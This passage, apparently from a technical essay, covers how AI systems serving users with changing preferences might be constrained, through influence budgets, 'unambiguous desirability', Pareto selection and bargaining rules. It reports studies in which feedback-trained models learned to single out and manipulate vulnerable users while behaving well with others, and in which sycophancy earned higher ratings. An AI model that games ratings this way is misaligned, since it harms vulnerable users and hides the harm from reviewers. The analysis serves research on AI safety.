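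An average effect can also be small because only a few people are affected. If an AI shifts 2% of its users by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average shift is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 39,000 people per group. If researchers knew in advance what makes someone susceptible, they could screen about 800 candidates per group to find 16 susceptible people, which would be enough to detect the effect.

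Effects that move users in opposite directions are easier to find. If half the users move up by half a standard deviation and half move down by the same amount, the average stays at zero, but the spread of attitudes grows by about 12%. A trial with 6,300 people per group would easily detect that. If 2% of users move by one standard deviation, the spread grows by only about 1%.

These calculations concern a single scale, but a bound on influence compares whole distributions over selves. With 1,024 equally common selves and 6,300 people per group, two groups drawn from the same population would appear to differ by a total variation of about 0.23 by chance. Reducing that noise to 0.05, the budget in Bob's example, would require about 130,000 people per group. In practice, a developer would have to group the selves into a few broad categories, or track a few traits without knowing whether they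 were the right ones.

### Training that finds susceptible users

Effects confined to a few people are a particular concern because training can produce them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

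A reviewer who reads conversations with 100 randomly chosen users will see two vulnerable users on average, but has a 13% chance of seeing none. Average user satisfaction would probably be very high, since the manipulated users are satisfied too.

Later studies with real people support parts of this mechanism. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic replies, which side with the user too readily, became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated the replies higher in quality and were more likely to come back, so a developer who trains on such ratings rewards sycophancy.

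Training on people's changes of mind also makes chatbots more persuasive. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. Open-source chatbots became 2.3 points more persuasive when the reply with the largest predicted effect was chosen from at least 12 candidates. For chatbots that leading companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

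To identify susceptible people, Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who became more distressed at parting from the AI while liking it less. Overall, 23% fitted this pattern. About one more person fitted it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When conversations with the relationship-seeking chatbot were also about emotional topics, it was one more person for every 11. Even so, the relationship-seeking versions had no effect on emotional health on average.

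In the 2025 persuasion experiments, giving the chatbot information about a person's attitudes or background added less than half a point on average, so tailored political arguments may be less dangerous than many people feared. But Williams and Carroll's models used tactics on a few users that they avoided with the rest. None of these trials tested whether a model trained on real users' feedback would learn to do the same.

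### Overlooked selves and imaginary ones

Errors in these measurements can make the constraints too loose or too strict. Unambiguous desirability requires every self to rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. If a developer recruits test subjects from a conspiracy forum and never meets anyone like natural Bob, every self on the list approves of conspiracy theories, and the constraint allows the AI to show them. A random sample reduces this risk, but a self that occurs in one person in 1,000 still has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

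Suppose the list includes a Bob who rates every word from the AI at −1 and silence at 0, perhaps because a few subjects answered the survey carelessly. The real Bob could never become this person, but his ratings would still rule out looking up the bus times, which both natural and influenced Bob want. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding an unreachable self makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy. It doesn't affect constrained real-time reward, which depends only on the selves that actually occur.

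A constraint on influence is instead vulnerable to errors in estimating how people would change without the AI. If 1% of people like Bob would be converted without the AI but the developer estimates 6%, a budget of five percentage points lets the AI raise the rate to 11%.

Noise in the estimates can also produce false vetoes. Suppose 100 selves all benefit from a policy, and each one's true benefit is twice the standard error of its estimate. Each self then has about a 2% chance of seeming to object. If the errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 will seem to object.

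Searching for the best policy makes an AI more likely to mistake a harmful policy for a harmless one. An AI that compares thousands of policies by their estimated rewards will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. It may pick a harmful policy because a gap in the data makes that policy look harmless.

### Acting only when the data show that it is safe

A developer who worries more about harm than about lost help can put the burden of proof on acting. For each self θ, let Δ_θ be the policy's advantage over inaction, EU_θ(π) − EU_θ(π_noop). A high-confidence version of unambiguous desirability then approves the policy only if

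estimated Δ_θ − 1.645 · s_θ / √n_θ ≥ 0 for every θ

Here n_θ is the number of independent observations of that self's advantage, and s_θ is their standard deviation. The left side is a cautious estimate that exceeds the true advantage only about 5% of the time. If a policy harms even one self on the list, the inequality will hold for that self at most about 5% of the time, so the chance of approving the policy is also at most about 5%, however many selves there are.

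The guarantee covers one policy that the developer chose before looking at the data. A developer who tests 20 harmful policies, each on separate data, has up to a 64% chance of approving at least one. The guarantee also covers only the selves on the list, so it doesn't protect natural Bob if nobody included him.

The drawback is that the AI may withhold help that everyone wants. For example, every self might truly gain 10 from a policy while individual observations have a standard deviation of 100.

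| Observations per self | Chance of approval with one self | Chance of approval with ten selves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | almost 0% |
| 400 | 64% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 51% |
| 2,500 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

The policy is equally good in every row. With less data, the margin for error is wider, so fewer good policies pass. Inaction always passes, even with no data, because its advantage over itself is exactly zero.

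The same approach works for a bound on influence, where the developer has to show that the distance from natural evolution is below the budget. In the simplest case, nobody is ever converted without the AI. If none of n users is converted with it, the developer can be 95% confident that the true conversion rate is below about 3/n. Establishing a limit of 5% therefore takes about 60 users, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. No number of users can establish a limit of zero, so a high-confidence version of the strict constraint would never approve an AI on trial data alone.

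There will usually be the least data about the selves that only the new AI can create, because none of them exist until someone uses it. If the AI must have evidence about those selves before it acts, it will never collect any. Someone has to test the AI first on a few people who know the risk, and the constraint can't protect them.

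## Acting only when every self prefers it to inaction

A bound on influence treats any change in a person as a cost, so it restricts Diana's trainer as much as Bob's conspiracy theories. Unambiguous desirability (UD), which Carroll and colleagues propose, puts no limit on how far the AI may change someone. Instead, it gives every self a veto. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable self θ

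Each self scores the whole course of the policy, including the steps when the person is a different self. Ties count as approval, so inaction always passes. A self has a veto if any policy could produce it, even if the policy under consideration never would.

If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories on k steps, natural Bob's total is 110k lower than for inaction, so UD forbids even one such step. UD does allow the AI to look up his bus times, which the strict constraint on influence forbade, because both Bobs rate this above inaction.

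UD can also be stricter than the constraint on influence. Suppose Bob's friends will convert him permanently after the first step, whatever the AI does. The constraint on influence then allows the AI to show him theories at every later step. Natural Bob scores that policy at 10 − 100(H − 1) and inaction at 10H, so UD forbids the policy, even though natural Bob exists for only one step. Carroll and colleagues point out that each of the other objectives they compare, including constrained real-time reward, can lead to a policy that some self rates below inaction.

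### Taylor's choice of career

An action can satisfy UD even when the selves disagree about what is best. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or do nothing and leave Taylor undecided. The numbers below are illustrative, but the rankings come from the original example, which lasts a single step.

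| Who judges | Persuade Taylor to cook | Persuade Taylor to teach | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Taylor as a cook | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The example is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about the best policy. But all three selves prefer either career to staying stuck, so both kinds of persuasion are unambiguously desirable, though this doesn't settle which one the AI should choose. If a ban on influence also covered the person's final self, the AI would do nothing.

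The result depends on how each self rates lives it will never lead. If Taylor as a cook would rate teaching at −1, below staying stuck, the AI could no longer persuade Taylor to teach, even though Taylor would never be that cook after becoming a teacher.

### What every self already rejects

UD also avoids a failure that Carroll and colleagues give as a reason to doubt real-time reward, in which the AI influences a person even though both of the person's selves prefer inaction. In their example, the first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the second scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20.

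Real-time reward favours influencing the person twice and then stopping, but each self, judging all three steps, prefers inaction:

| Who judges | Do nothing for three steps | Influence twice, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| First self, at every step | 15 | 5 |
| Second self, at every step | 75 | 65 |
| Whichever self is present | 15 | 45 |

Each step of influence costs both selves 5 points, so inaction is the only policy that satisfies UD.

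If a person's selves would all rather be left alone, Carroll and colleagues see no reason for the AI to overrule them by comparing one self's scores with another's. They therefore reject, on grounds of autonomy, the argument that the second self is happier because it scores everything highly, and that the AI does the person a favour by bringing it about.

The comparison also makes the AI's behaviour depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose the second self subtracted 20 from all its scores. It would give 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, so its preferences would be the same as before. But the real-time total for influencing twice would fall from 45 to 5, below the 15 for inaction.

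UD has no such problem. If every score R_θ becomes a_θ·R_θ + b_θ, where a_θ is positive, then both totals for that self gain the same amount, b_θ·H, and the difference between them becomes

a_θ · [ EU_θ(π) − EU_θ(π_noop) ]

The sign stays the same, so the self approves the same policies as before. Each self can have its own a_θ and b_θ, so the designer doesn't need to know whether 10 points from one self are worth as much as 10 from another. The designer still has to rely on the numerical scores within each self, because UD adds them across steps and averages them over chance outcomes.

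Real-time reward encourages natural Bob and influenced Bob to keep exaggerating their scores to outbid each other. UD also prevents this, because it does not depend on the scale of the scores. Natural Bob's honest −100 is enough for a veto, and no score from influenced Bob can outweigh it.

Lying can still benefit a person, however. Suppose a policy shows Bob a conspiracy theory with probability p at each step and otherwise looks up his bus times. Natural Bob rates it at 20(1 − p) − 100p per step, which is at least 10 when p is at most 1 in 12. If he claimed to rate theories at −1,000, the limit on p would fall to about 1 in 100.

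A self can also block a policy it finds acceptable to get one it prefers. If Taylor the cook claimed to rate teaching at −20, teaching would fail and the AI could only recommend cooking. Taylor the teacher could do the same to cooking. If both did, even tossing a coin between the careers would fail, because each self's reported ratings would give the coin toss a score of −5, and Taylor would stay stuck. Selves that don't exist yet can't misreport their scores, but the designer has to estimate those scores by asking people who are already cooks or teachers, who may have their own views about what everybody else should do.

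### Participants, choosers and people who are glad afterwards

Economists who design auctions and contracts use a similar rule, called a participation constraint, which requires that each participant expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away. UD applies this rule to one person's successive selves, with inaction in place of staying away. Unlike a bidder, natural Bob cannot enforce the constraint by leaving once the AI has converted him, so the designer has to exercise Bob's veto for him, using an estimate of what he would want.

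Both rules depend on expected results. If an AI's help has a 90% chance of being worth 100 to every self and a 10% chance of being worth −500, its expected value is 40. If inaction is worth 10, every self prefers the help, even though one time in ten it leaves them all much worse off.

The closest idea in welfare economics is unambiguous choice, which B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They wanted to judge people's welfare from their choices even when those choices depend on mood or on how someone presents the options. On their strict criterion, one option beats another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances. If someone picks salad over cake after lunch but cake over salad before it, neither option beats the other. If the same person never picks a stale sandwich when salad or cake is available,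 both beat the sandwich.

In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, circumstances play the role that selves play in UD, and adding more circumstances can only remove verdicts. The two approaches differ in two main ways. Bernheim and Rangel start from choices between options, while UD needs each self to score entire policies, including what happens to later selves. They also let the analyst disregard choices that rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding, whereas UD counts every reachable self.

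The question of when approval should count also arises for nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without taking any option away. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets this as a hypothetical question for the person after the nudge, when they have had time to reflect, have all the relevant evidence and are free of irrational habits of thought. (The wording leaves room for other readings. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations, and that the book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either.)

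Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a nudge relies on the judgment of a self that the nudge may have created. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a government nudges a man who would rather stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test of later approval. Cardiff University's *Nudging for Changing Selves*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might pass. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein acknowledging that people may be grateful for a nudge they did not want.

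The question can mislead even without manipulation. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around age forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait.

Another problem, which Paul and Sunstein (2025) raise in *As Judged by Themselves*, is that people may be happy with a life-changing decision whichever option they choose, so their later approval doesn't favour either option. Taylor, for example, will be glad to cook after becoming a cook and glad to teach after becoming a teacher.

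An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the nudge. The man who prefers to stay childless then blocks it, so Deborah waits. With only two selves, this requirement is almost the same as UD. Pettigrew finds that the repair still fails.

### When everyone agrees on a worse life

Pettigrew's counterexample is a different would-be parent. Before adopting, this man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, his values change, and he then values parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. Both selves prefer adoption, so both approve the nudge. But he would go from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12, and Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret.

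Pettigrew's solution is to keep the requirement of approval at both times but change what each self reports. Instead of stating only its own preference, each self should take a weighted average of how all the selves in a given life would value that life. The person chooses the weights, within some moral limits. If the man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, adoption scores

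¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

A childless life scores 120, because his values would not change. He therefore rejects adoption before it happens, and the nudge fails.

UD has the same weakness as the plain before-and-after test, and Carroll and colleagues give an example involving an AI. Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target. The AI can raise the target to three or four by making him anxious about dehydration, or leave him alone.

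Charlie's score for a day combines his disappointment at missing the target with the cost of his anxiety. With a target of two, he gives −1 to a day with one unit of water and 0 to a day with two. With a target of three, he gives −5 to a day with two units. These values fit a simple formula, in which s is what he drinks, θ is his target, and c_θ is the cost of the anxiety that goes with that target:

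R_θ(s) = −|θ − s| − c_θ

Here c_2 is 0 and c_3 is 4. The cost for a target of four is left as c_4, because its size turns out not to matter. If the AI raises the target to three, Charlie drinks two units a day instead of one:

| Who judges | One unit a day (inaction) | Two units a day (after the AI raises the target to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie with a target of two | −1 | 0 |
| Charlie with a target of three | −6 | −5 |
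| Charlie with a target of four | −3 − c_4 | −2 − c_4 |

Every version of Charlie prefers the second column by one point a day, so the rule permits the AI to make him anxious. But Charlie's score for his own days falls from −1 to −5. An AI maximizing real-time reward, the objective that led it to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, would leave Charlie alone. Carroll and colleagues list raising the target to three as the best policy under ParetoUD, their objective based on UD, and mark the result as hard to assess.

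UD doesn't account for the anxiety because the amount it subtracts from a score depends only on which self is judging. A Charlie with a target of three is anxious whichever column he judges, so the anxiety cancels out when he compares them, and a Charlie with a target of two doesn't feel it. Neither self can score the change from one to the other. The same is true of Bob's selves. If looking up his bus times converted him to conspiracy theories every time, both selves would still give three lookups a total of 60, and UD would still allow them.

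Carroll and colleagues suggest letting each self score changes from one self to another. If Charlie could count the four points of anxiety before he felt them, he would give the second column −4 and veto it. That would solve the problem in this example if he could predict what the anxiety would be like.

Pettigrew's weights also favor inaction in Charlie's case. With three quarters of the weight on his present self, the anxious life scores ¾ × 0 + ¼ × (−5) = −1.25 a day, slightly below the −1 for inaction. The weights reverse UD's result in other cases too, but the new result doesn't always seem safer. The table applies the same three-to-one split to four examples.

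| Proposed change | Judged only afterwards | Approval by every self (UD) | Pettigrew's weighted scores, before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge the contented childless man to adopt | approve | reject | approve (38 against 12) |
| Nudge the man who will be unhappy either way once he adopts | approve | approve | reject (99 against 120) |
| Make Charlie anxious | approve | approve | reject (−1.25 against −1) |
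| Influence the person whose second self scores everything highly | reject | reject | approve (20 against 15) |

In the first row, the man values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8 before adopting, then at 4 and 128 afterwards. His future enthusiasm outweighs his present reluctance unless he gives his present self about 97% of the weight. Pettigrew originally presents approval of this nudge as the wrong verdict, but his final test approves it. He can defend the change by saying that if the man chose those weights, he would now be deciding for his whole life. But a government that wanted to override the man's present wishes could presumably use the same defence.

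The last row is harder to accept, because the influence passes the weighted test even though neither self wants it. It also passes afterwards if the second self gives itself at least as much weight as the first. Subtracting 20 from every score the second self gives would again reverse the result.

The disagreement is about whether a fall from 120 to 12 means that someone's life is going worse or only that the person uses numbers differently. If the person's life is going worse, UD ignores obvious misery. But an AI that counts such differences has a reason to create selves who give high scores. For example, with three quarters of the weight on natural Bob, three steps of conspiracy theories fail Pettigrew's test if influenced Bob rates each step at 100. If the AI could make him fanatical enough to rate each at 350, the policy would score ¾ × (−300) + ¼ × 1,050 = 37.5, above the 30 for inaction,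 and would pass.

Natural Bob could prevent this by giving his fanatical self no weight. Pettigrew allows that for selves whose values the person finds morally abhorrent. The test then depends on which selves Bob would disown and how he would weight the rest, and many people have never thought about either question. Pettigrew suggests inferring the weights from what people say and how they and others have chosen in the past, but concedes that the necessary knowledge is hard to obtain. If someone has not yet chosen any weights, Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over that person's life, to take advantage of that. It may act only on strong evidence of how the person would choose. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day might reasonably be held to the same rule.

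### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Unanimous approval can rest on mistakes even when nobody ends up miserable. The economist Philippe Mongin called agreement spurious when people support the same option only because their disagreements about facts offset their disagreements about values.

Suppose an assistant can accept a transfer to a new office on Alice's behalf. The office may be busy or quiet. Ambitious Alice rates a busy office at 10 and a quiet one at −30, and is 90% sure it will be busy. Weary Alice rates a quiet office at 10 and a busy one at −30, and is 90% sure it will be quiet. Staying put is worth 0 to both. Each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 from the transfer, so both approve.

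But no single forecast could justify their agreement. Let p be the probability that the office will be busy. Ambitious Alice gains on average from the transfer only if p is above 75%, and weary Alice only if p is below 25%. If the true probability is 50%, both selves lose 10 on average.

Whether UD avoids the mistake depends on how the designer builds the model. If the modeled state of the world includes whether the office is busy, each self rates the two outcomes separately and the model supplies the probability. Both totals are then −10 at a probability of 50%, and UD rejects the transfer. But if the designer asks each self to rate accepting the transfer, the ratings already include the mistaken forecasts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques for learning rewards don't separate beliefs from preferences, so the second kind of rating is more likely.

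Separating outcomes from forecasts works only for uncertainties that the designer thought of. It also fails if every self shares the same mistake. If every version of Charlie overestimates how much water he needs, all of them will approve of drinking more, even though a better-informed Charlie would object.

UD offers some protection against an AI that creates false beliefs to win approval. Bob may be grateful for a warning that his friends are spies once the AI has persuaded him it is true, but his earlier self, who has not yet heard the warning, can still veto it. If that earlier self prefers silence to such warnings, the AI cannot overcome his objection by deceiving him.

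A more ambitious remedy from the nudge literature is to ask what each self would approve if it had all the evidence and made no errors of reasoning. Both versions of Alice would then have the same evidence about the office. But someone has to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew considers a worker who puts £140 a month into a pension and could put in £200, but cares so little about life in retirement that the extra £60 doesn't seem worth it. The idealised worker would approve of a nudge towards £200 if that lack of concern is irrational, but not if it is merely a preference.

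Pettigrew would nearly always use the worker's own idea of rationality, unless it rests on misleading evidence. This may not settle which idea an AI should use when it serves a changing person because, as Pettigrew himself suggests, the change may also affect the person's idea of rationality.

### Selves shaped before the comparison starts

Sometimes every self is well informed, but they agree because the person has stopped wanting what is out of reach, which should worry the designer. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. The philosopher Jon Elster examined them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

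Suppose Alice once wanted to be a doctor but could not afford to train, and has since come to dislike the idea. Her AI assistant now finds a full scholarship. She rates help with the application at −5, inaction at 0 and help with a typing course at 5. If she had begun medical training, she would rate the application at 50 and the typing course at 1. UD allows the typing course and forbids the application, because she now rates the application below inaction. One can defend this as respect for what she now wants, but her present wishes are partly the result of having had no money, and the AI must treat them exactly as if she had considered medicine carefully and turned it down.

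Past influence can also make UD too permissive, by making inaction worse. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year may rate its sudden silence at −50 a day. She rates a new version that steers her away from her friends at −20. If every self she could still become is equally dependent, they all prefer the new version to silence, so UD allows it. Before she met the chatbot, she would have rated silence at 0 and refused the new version.

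Participation constraints have the same limitation. A worker whose only alternative is hunger will accept a very bad contract, and that contract satisfies the constraint. In both cases, whoever can worsen the alternative can get agreement to almost anything slightly better than it.

The designer could prevent this by starting the comparison on the day the user first used the chatbot. Inaction would then mean that the chatbot never spoke to her, and the self she was on that day would still be reachable and could veto the new version. But this would not help if another company's chatbot had already made her dependent.

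A later starting date can also remove the selves most likely to object. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, and nothing the AI does could change him back, natural Bob is not reachable and has no veto. The only remaining self rates conspiracy theories at 100 and silence at −100, so showing him theories at every step is unambiguously desirable. An AI that starts with natural Bob cannot convert him to remove his veto, because he vetoes every theory from the first step. But if the developer makes a new list of reachable selves each year, anything that permanently converts Bob during the first year, including a fault in the AI, removes natural Bob from the second year's list.

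## Choosing among the policies that every self accepts

An AI can satisfy unambiguous desirability (UD) by doing nothing forever, because UD requires only that a policy be no worse than inaction. UD allows Bob's AI to look up his bus times, but it also allows the AI to stay silent, even though natural Bob and influenced Bob would both prefer the help.

Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition. A UD policy π is Pareto efficient if there is no other UD policy π′ with

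EU_θ(π′) ≥ EU_θ(π) for every reachable self θ, and EU_θ(π′) > EU_θ(π) for at least one

ParetoUD is the objective of finding a policy that meets both conditions. It rules out silence for Bob's AI and leaving Taylor stuck between two careers, but it doesn't rank cooking against teaching. Economists who model a person as a series of selves often use the Pareto criterion too, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that it likewise leaves many options unranked.

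### A lottery between two rejected actions

Suppose Alice is a keen runner, but a painting course would turn her into a keen painter. Her assistant chooses once whether to book a running course, book a painting course or do nothing.

| Who judges | Running course | Painting course | Do nothing | Toss a coin between the courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice as a runner | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice as a painter | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

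Each course alone fails UD, because one self rates it below inaction. But a policy can also be a lottery that books running with probability p and painting otherwise. The runner then expects 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, and the painter expects −p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 4p. The runner accepts the lottery if p is at least 1/4, and the painter accepts it if p is at most 3/4.

Every lottery in that range is also Pareto efficient. The two expected gains add up to 2, so raising one lowers the other, and giving inaction any probability reduces the total. Inaction is not Pareto efficient, since both selves prefer the coin toss.

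Alice's selves agree only before the draw. Whichever course is drawn, one of them ends up a point worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. If the assistant checked UD again after the coin landed, that self would veto the booking and the assistant would do nothing. The lottery therefore works only if the assistant commits to the result. It is also hard to audit, because the record of a single booking looks the same whether the assistant tossed a fair coin or favoured running.

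A designer could forbid the AI to randomise, so that every self has to accept each possible action on its own. In Alice's case, only inaction meets that requirement.

If the choice comes up more than once, taking turns is better than tossing a coin. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents who face the same task twice. Each time, one agent can do the whole task and bear a burden of 10, or they can split it and bear 8 each. If they take turns, each bears 10 in total. If they toss a coin each time, each still bears 10 on average, but half the time one agent does the task twice and bears 20. Similarly, if Alice's assistant can book two courses, booking one of each gives each self a guaranteed gain of 2. But a move to another country or a choice of career may come up only once.

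### Why no score for individual outcomes will do

Most of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare score each trajectory, the full record of what the AI did and which selves the person went through. The best policy is the one with the highest average score. If ParetoUD could be expressed this way, developers could train an AI by scoring one conversation at a time.

Alice's case shows that this is impossible. Suppose some score made the coin toss optimal. The toss's expected score is the average of the scores for running and painting, so it can be the highest only if those two scores are equal. But then always booking the running course would also be optimal, and the painter vetoes that policy. In general, at least one deterministic policy maximises any given trajectory score, but in Alice's case no deterministic policy satisfies ParetoUD.

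Carroll and colleagues write ParetoUD as a maximisation of the number of selves that accept a policy, plus one if the policy is Pareto efficient. Every term in that sum depends on the policy's averages, so a single trajectory isn't enough to compute it.

Researchers who train AIs on several objectives at once also make this distinction. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) separates methods that average the results and then score the average from methods that score each result and then average the scores, and warns that the two can lead to very different policies. For Alice, suppose the score is the gain of whichever self gains least. The coin toss then scores 1 and beats inaction if we average each self's gains first, but scores −1 and loses if we score each outcome first.

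A developer who wants a policy that satisfies ParetoUD therefore has to estimate averages over many interactions for every self. The developer cannot tell whether a policy satisfies it by rating transcripts one by one, as most chatbot training does.

### Dividing the gains

ParetoUD allows any of Alice's lotteries with p between 1/4 and 3/4, including p = 1/4, where the painter gains 2 and the runner gains nothing. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily and leave fairer methods to future work.

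Three possible rules are to maximise a weighted sum of the selves' gains over inaction, the smallest gain, or the product of the gains, which is the mathematician John Nash's solution for bargaining. In the example above, the smallest gain and the product are both largest at an even chance. The sum with equal weights is the same for every lottery, but if the runner's weight is even slightly larger, maximising the sum selects p = 3/4, which gives the runner the whole gain.

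The rules differ more clearly if the runner values the running course at 7 instead of 3. The acceptable range is then 12.5% to 75%.

| Rule | Chance of running | Runner's gain | Painter's gain | Chance of running if the painter's scores are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary choice | 12.5% to 75% | 0 to 5 | 2.5 to 0 | 12.5% to 75% |
| Equal-weight sum | 75% | 5 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Largest minimum gain | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 65% |
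| Nash bargaining | 44% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 44% |

The last column shows whether a rule needs scores on a common scale. Multiplying all the painter's scores by ten changes none of her preferences, but it reverses the result of the equal-weight sum, which now gives her everything. Maximising the smallest gain, by contrast, gives her less of what she wants, because her gain now looks large. A self would therefore want to exaggerate its scores under the first rule and understate them under the second.

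Nash bargaining selects the same policy if one self's gains are all multiplied by ten, because every policy's product of gains is also multiplied by ten. That makes it a natural choice to use with UD, which also works without a common scale.

A theorem that Hall and colleagues review supports the same choice. Suppose a rule must follow unanimous preferences, rank any two outcomes without reference to others, and not change abruptly when scores change slightly. With at least three outcomes and scores that cannot be compared across agents, the only such rules let one agent decide everything. For a changing person, that would mean returning to a single authoritative self. Other rules become possible if they may also refer to one fixed benchmark, and the rule that then emerges is Nash's. UD already uses inaction as a benchmark.

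The designer can apply Nash's rule only to policies that pass UD. The product of two losses is positive, so a policy that leaves each of two selves 10 points worse off would otherwise score 100 and beat every lottery. If one self can't gain from any acceptable policy, every product is zero, so inaction scores the same as a policy that helps the other selves. Ranking policies by the smallest gain has the same problem. Under either rule, the designer can compare only the other selves' gains and still let that self veto policies.

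Another way to handle different scales is to rescale each self's scores so that its worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use this normalisation for groups of people. But adding up the normalised scores makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. In the second version of Alice's case, the normalised sum is equal for every lottery. If we add a pottery course that the runner rates at 0 and the painter at −5, the sum favours the runner as strongly as UD allows, although the assistant would never book pottery. Alamdari and colleagues prefer methods that use only how each person ranks the policies, which rescaling the scores cannot change.

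The choice of rule can matter a great deal for safety. Natural Bob will accept a conspiracy theory at one step in 12, on average, if the AI looks up his bus times at the other steps, and influenced Bob prefers this mix to bus times alone. This policy satisfies ParetoUD, so under that rule an AI can include harm that one self hates if it also provides enough help that every self wants.

Nash bargaining, maximising the smallest gain, and maximising an equally weighted sum of gains all avoid this and give Bob only bus times. But if influenced Bob has more than one and a half times natural Bob's weight, the sum is highest when Bob gets as many conspiracy theories as natural Bob will tolerate.

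### Solving small problems

If the designer knows the whole DR-MDP and it is small, a standard computer method can find a ParetoUD policy. The method doesn't search through policies directly. It works with x_t(s, θ, a), the probability that at step t the world is in state s, the person is at θ and the AI takes action a. These frequencies have to satisfy four conditions:

1. None of them is negative.
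2. At the first step, they add up to the known starting probabilities.
3. At each later step, they follow from the step before: Σ_a x_{t+1}(s′, θ′, a) = Σ_{s,θ,a} T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) · x_t(s, θ, a).
4. Every self φ accepts the result: Σ_t Σ_{s,θ,a} x_t(s, θ, a) · r_φ(s, θ, a) ≥ EU_φ(π_noop).

Here r_φ(s, θ, a) is the average score that self φ gives to action a in that situation. The fourth condition adds one constraint per self. The computer maximises a weighted sum of the selves' totals. Any positive weights produce a ParetoUD policy, because if another UD policy were better for one self and no worse for the rest, its weighted sum would be higher.

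The objective and constraints are all sums of frequencies multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear programme, which ordinary software solves reliably. Maximising the smallest gain also takes a linear programme, though a second one may be needed to make the result Pareto efficient. Nash bargaining takes a convex programme, which is slightly harder to solve.

To turn the frequencies back into a policy, the designer divides x_t(s, θ, a) by the total for that situation. This leaves the policy undefined in situations it never reaches. Hall and colleagues assign random actions there, which is harmless if the model is right. Since models of people are often wrong, inaction seems a better default.

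Backward induction, the more familiar method for MDPs, starts at the last step and works backward, finding the best action in each situation. It fails here because whether the AI may book painting in one situation depends on how often it books running in others. As *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains, the best policy under such constraints may have to choose some actions at random.

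For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that with r constraints, some optimal policy randomizes among at most r + 1 deterministic policies. The same geometric argument applies over a fixed number of steps, so two selves need a mixture of at most three policies, while a thousand selves could need as many as 1,001.

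### When the list of selves is long

With 1,024 selves (ten yes-or-no traits), five actions, ten steps and a single world state, the programme has 51,200 frequencies and 1,024 vetoes. Each veto may involve every frequency, so there are about 52 million scores, which is large but manageable. With twenty traits, there are over a million selves and about 55 trillion scores. The size grows with the square of the number of selves because each self is both someone the person might become and a judge of all the others.

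If selves vary continuously, such as by how much Bob trusts conspiracy theories on a scale from 0 to 100, there are infinitely many vetoes. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms for problems with a continuous range of constraints. One of them uses an exchange method, which solves the problem with a few constraints, looks for others that the solution violates, adds them and solves the problem again.

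For ParetoUD, the second step is to find the self who objects most to a proposed policy. If scores depend on θ in a complicated way, the search may miss that self, who then has no veto. Continuous selves also make the frequencies continuous, so the designer has to approximate those too.

If every score changes linearly as Bob's trust rises from 0 to 100, so does his gain over inaction. The gain is then lowest at one end of the range, so we only need to check Bob at trust levels 0 and 100. Similarly, we can ignore the veto of any self whose scores are an average of other selves' scores.

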